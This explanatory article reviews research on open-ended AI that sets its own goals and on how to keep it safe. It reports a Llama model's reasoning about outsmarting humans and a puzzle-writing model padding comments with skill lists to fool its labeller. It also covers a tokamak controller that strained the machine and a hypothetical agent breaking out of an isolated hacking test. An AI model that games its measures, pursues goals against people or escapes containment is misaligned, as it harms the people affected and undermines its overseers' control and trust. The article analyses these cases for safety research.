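Zhao and colleagues compare the maths gains of the first two models, 10.9 and 15.2 points, with an average gain of 0.65 points in six models that other teams had trained on human-written programming problems. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because four of those six models started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in maths and had less room to improve. The fair comparison is between models that started from the Coder model. The new method raised the Coder model's maths score by 15.2 points, still much more than the 3.6 and 4.6 points gained by the other teams' two models.

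The choice of exercises mattered less than their variety. In tests on the first model, the combined average for maths and code was 46.8. It fell to 45.4 when the researchers trained the solver but not the proposer, to 43.8 when the proposer used a fixed prompt instead of seeing earlier exercises, and to 43.3 when all the exercises were deduction. The humanoid robot likewise did fairly well when objects were chosen at random, provided that it practised with all of them.

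### Did the training create the ability?

A higher score after training doesn't prove the ability is new. Zhao and colleagues tested each model on a single answer per problem, always taking the most likely next token. A model that could already solve a problem in one attempt out of ten would usually fail this test, so training might only have made the successful approach more likely.

In the same paper, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4 in maths after training on self-set code exercises and 38.5 after training on 8,500 human-written maths problems. The ordinary instruction-following version scored 37.0. These similar scores also suggest that the different kinds of training may all draw out an ability the base model already had. Zhao and colleagues also cite work in which reinforcement learning on one human-written example nearly matched training on thousands.

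The researchers could check this by giving the untrained model several hundred attempts at each problem that only the trained model solves. If the untrained model never succeeded, the case for a new ability would be much stronger.

It's also doubtful that the improvement in maths was unintended, since the team set out to improve reasoning in general and chose the maths benchmarks to measure it. Some of the models' habits are better examples of unplanned results. When writing programs, the models often put step-by-step plans in the comments. When looking for an input that would produce a given output, they tried one candidate after another and corrected themselves, and their answers to these exercises grew longest during training. No rule required either habit, but both help to solve the exercises.

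The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". In the example they print, the stated aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", though this isn't evidence that the model can do so. They found several such passages and conclude that these systems still need human oversight. But they don't report how often the passages occur or whether the original Llama also produces them, so it's unclear whether self-set goals contributed to them.

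### Evolving models and tasks together

AC/DC, the program that merges and alters language models while a larger model writes tasks for them, searches more widely. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, each model has a list of ones and zeros showing which tasks it solves. The program always keeps the best performer. It scores every other model by the average distance between its list and the most similar lists among better-performing models, so a weak model can be kept if it solves tasks that stronger ones fail. The task writer makes an existing task harder, easier or simply different, depending on how many models pass it.

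The researchers measured *coverage*, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Groups of eight evolved models covered 2.99% more than GPT-4o on average, and groups of three covered 4.52% less. But GPT-4o answered each question only once. On questions with four options, eight models guessing at random would cover 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, so a large group can achieve high coverage with little knowledge.

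A more informative control gives one ordinary model the same number of attempts, with some randomness in its answers. The table shows how much more the evolved groups covered.

| Family of starting models | Three models against three attempts | Eight models against eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | −0.45% | −1.04% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.40% | +0.61% |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.49% | +1.54% |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +9.35% | +7.04% |

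The average advantage is 2.45% for three models and 2.04% for eight, but nearly all of it comes from DeepSeek. Without that family, the averages are 0.15% and 0.37%, so evolution gave the Qwen models hardly anything that repeated sampling couldn't provide. DeepSeek's larger advantage may come from merging skills that its different starting models already had. To show a new ability, the researchers would need a task that none of the starting models solves and that an evolved model solves reliably.

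AC/DC discards any task that no current model can solve. This removes broken tasks, but it also removes the tasks that would best reveal a new ability if a later model solved one, so AC/DC is poorly suited to finding them. A robot's explorer can keep impossible goals because it reuses the outcomes of failed attempts, whereas AC/DC mostly learns from a failed task that the task is too hard.

### Surprises with and without an assigned reward

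*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Over 100 researchers worked on the projects, and 16 of the accounts are new. The collection can't show how common such surprises are, because the researchers chose the cases for being surprising. Most of the cases involve an assigned reward, but a few help to separate the effects of exploration from those of reward.

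The clearest case of exploration comes from a simulated humanoid. The usual benchmark restarts a run when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves the time it would spend thrashing on the floor. Batra and colleagues removed that rule and searched for many different gaits. They described each gait by the proportion of time that each foot touched the ground, and assumed that a value near 0 for both feet was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot dropped to the ground and propelled itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet barely touching the ground.

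The gait was a surprise, but it fell within the goal space because the researchers had included zero contact in the range of the search, without believing that the robot could achieve it. The method was also a form of quality-diversity search, which scored the robot on how well it moved forward, so the case is not purely one of intrinsic motivation.

ACES, a program that sets itself goals, shows how a search can appear to gain abilities it lacks. It generates programming puzzles and tries to collect one for every combination of ten skills (1,024 combinations if each skill is either present or absent). One language model writes a puzzle for a target combination, and a second labels the skills the puzzle needs. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that listed impressive skills above simple, unrelated code. The second model copied these lists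 into its labels, so the archive filled with puzzles that seemed diverse but were no more varied than before. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

In one reward-driven case, reinforcement learning controlled the magnets of a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that confines hot plasma. The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils intended for another purpose in a way that strained the machine. Nobody had designed this new strategy, which came from an ordinary assigned reward. The physicists asked the team not to use it again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it. The retrained controller kept the plasma under control without the strain.

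Unintended abilities therefore don't require self-set goals. Self-set goals may still make them more likely or more varied. To test this fairly, researchers would train two groups of agents in the same environment for the same time, one on assigned goals and the other on goals the agents set themselves, and count the unintended abilities in each group.

Even dramatic behaviour that nobody requested can reveal little about agents that set their own goals. Suppose a developer tests its agents' hacking skills on an isolated network, and the agents break out and attack another company's computers. Nobody would have requested the attack, but the agents would still have been working on an assigned test, so the attack would be weak evidence about self-set goals and better evidence that isolation can fail.

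### Can an agent fool itself?

An agent that chooses its own rewards could succeed trivially by rewarding itself for everything. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes five criteria for a good rule for choosing goals. The rule should let the agent cover a wide range of goals, expand that range efficiently, and reuse calculations it already makes when pursuing a goal. It should also resist self-deception and not depend on small choices about how to describe the situation.

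Gershman's own rule favours goals for which the agent does better than it expected:

U = V − V̂.

Here V is the reward that the agent can expect from pursuing the goal, with later rewards counting for less, and V̂ is its current estimate of V. Suppose a familiar goal has V = 0.9 and V̂ = 0.9, while a less familiar one has V = 0.5 and V̂ = 0.2. The familiar goal scores 0 and the other scores 0.3, so the agent chooses the less familiar one. If the agent made every state rewarding, it would soon expect reward everywhere and U would fall to zero. It could keep U high by learning slowly, but it would then collect less reward, which a fuller version of the rule also takes into account.

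This should keep an agent from getting stuck on one easy goal or rewarding itself for nothing, but it doesn't correct a faulty measure of success, such as the labels in ACES. None of the five criteria covers whether people want the agent to pursue the goals it picks.

### The case that unpredictable systems are unsafe

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended searches are harder to control than ordinary training. They distinguish the designer's *ideal objective*, the *explicit incentives* that drive the search, and the *agent incentives* that the resulting agents come to pursue. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive usually translates the objective directly, as when a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which pressures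 will eventually produce something useful, so the designer can infer much less from it about the result.

Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is evolution, which explicitly rewards survival and reproduction, not intelligence, yet produced human beings. People pursue food, sex and status, which once served reproduction but often no longer do. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

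They also see a benefit in this divergence. People can question their own desires, and much of what they value, such as justice and art, does little for reproduction. A designer might therefore want agents that go beyond the incentives that shaped them, whereas most work on AI safety tries to keep an agent's goals close to the designer's. But the evolutionary example offers limited reassurance, because it is a single case and people judge the outcome by values that evolution gave them.

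*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance may stop working as a system changes. Suppose a robot can only roll, and its designer tells it to stay in one room. If the robot later learns to throw things or send messages, it can affect the next room without breaking the rule. The paper concludes that designers must keep updating their guidance. It also argues that an open-ended system's values can emerge from interactions among its agents, models and tools, so there may be no single objective to inspect.

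Some unpredictability seems unavoidable. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas, 2023) defines an open-ended process as one that never stops producing, from time to time, things an observer considers novel. If the designers are the observers and can list everything it will produce in advance, the process isn't open-ended for them. Dharna and colleagues accept this and want systems that can "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions".

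An unpredictable system is dangerous only if it can acquire harmful abilities and people can't detect or contain them in time. A designer who can't predict which of a thousand harmless gaits a robot will learn has little to worry about. Unpredictability is also a matter of degree. Ecoffet and colleagues mention the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's question of whether evolution would produce human-level intelligence again if it started over, and describe the evidence so far as nuanced. Researchers can restart an artificial search as often as their computing resources allow. They could train ten agents from different random starts, record the unintended skills of the first five, and count how many of those skills the other five also acquire. If most of the skills recur, designers could use a small trial run to anticipate what agents would learn in a larger one of the same kind.

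Supporters of open-ended AI also take the problem seriously. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats solving the safety problems of open-endedness as a minimum requirement for any system worth building. It recommends working on safety and open-endedness together, because the safety solutions may depend on how a system works. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing and about whether people can constrain such systems without losing the discoveries that make them useful.

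### What the proposed constraints cost

Restricting goals or actions can have very little effect on performance. The tokamak controller still did its job without the forbidden coils. But the team knew which coils to remove only because the controller had already used them and specialists had recognised the danger. A designer who restricts a system in advance has to guess what to rule out, and may never find out what the restriction excluded. For example, no search could have found the humanoid's gait on the hips while the benchmark kept its height rule.

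Restricting an agent's goals can also keep it from learning skills it needs for other tasks. If the designer removes the 20 positions inside the cupboard from the kitchen robot's goals, the robot may never learn to pull a handle, and may then fail to open a drawer that the designer wants opened.

A network trained on a restricted goal space can still learn abilities outside it. The models in *Absolute Zero* practised only on code but also improved at maths. This transfer was welcome, but the same mechanism could produce unwelcome skills, so designers have to test for abilities outside the goal space as well as inside it.

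Another approach lets people supply a purpose and leaves the detailed goals to the agent. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) describes open-ended learning as reinforcement learning that maximises the acquisition of knowledge and skills instead of external reward. Nothing in that objective favours useful skills over useless ones. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025), a person tells a robot the purpose aloud, and a language model identifies the relevant objects in front of the robot. The robot still explores and sets its own tasks, but concentrates on those objects.

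This should save many trials, but the language model might ignore an object whose usefulness isn't obvious. For example, the humanoid robot's left joystick controlled nothing, so a language model told to "make a sound" would reasonably leave it out. Yet when the robot aimed for that joystick, it sometimes hit the useful one. The robot could guard against such omissions by using a fixed share of its trials on objects the language model rejected, though this would make its search less focused.

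A robot given a purpose can also choose how to achieve it. One told to keep the kitchen tidy might learn to hide things in the oven, so the person still has to check its methods.

Sandboxing lets an agent explore freely in a place where its actions can do little harm, such as a simulator or a computer with no outside connection. The system in *Absolute Zero* rejects any exercise that uses packages on a list of risky ones. Sandboxing also limits discovery to what the sandbox contains. An agent that practises only on short, deterministic programs can't learn from a changing website or a faulty sensor. A simulated robot may learn a trick that works only because of an error in the simulator.

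A sandbox also limits the agent only during training. The agent keeps its abilities when it leaves, so someone has to examine them before then. With a memory-based explorer, people can delete unwanted stored interventions. They can't delete a skill from a neural network this way, and further training may only hide it. But a designer who chooses a memory-based explorer for safety gives up many of the abilities that a trained network might have gained by generalising.
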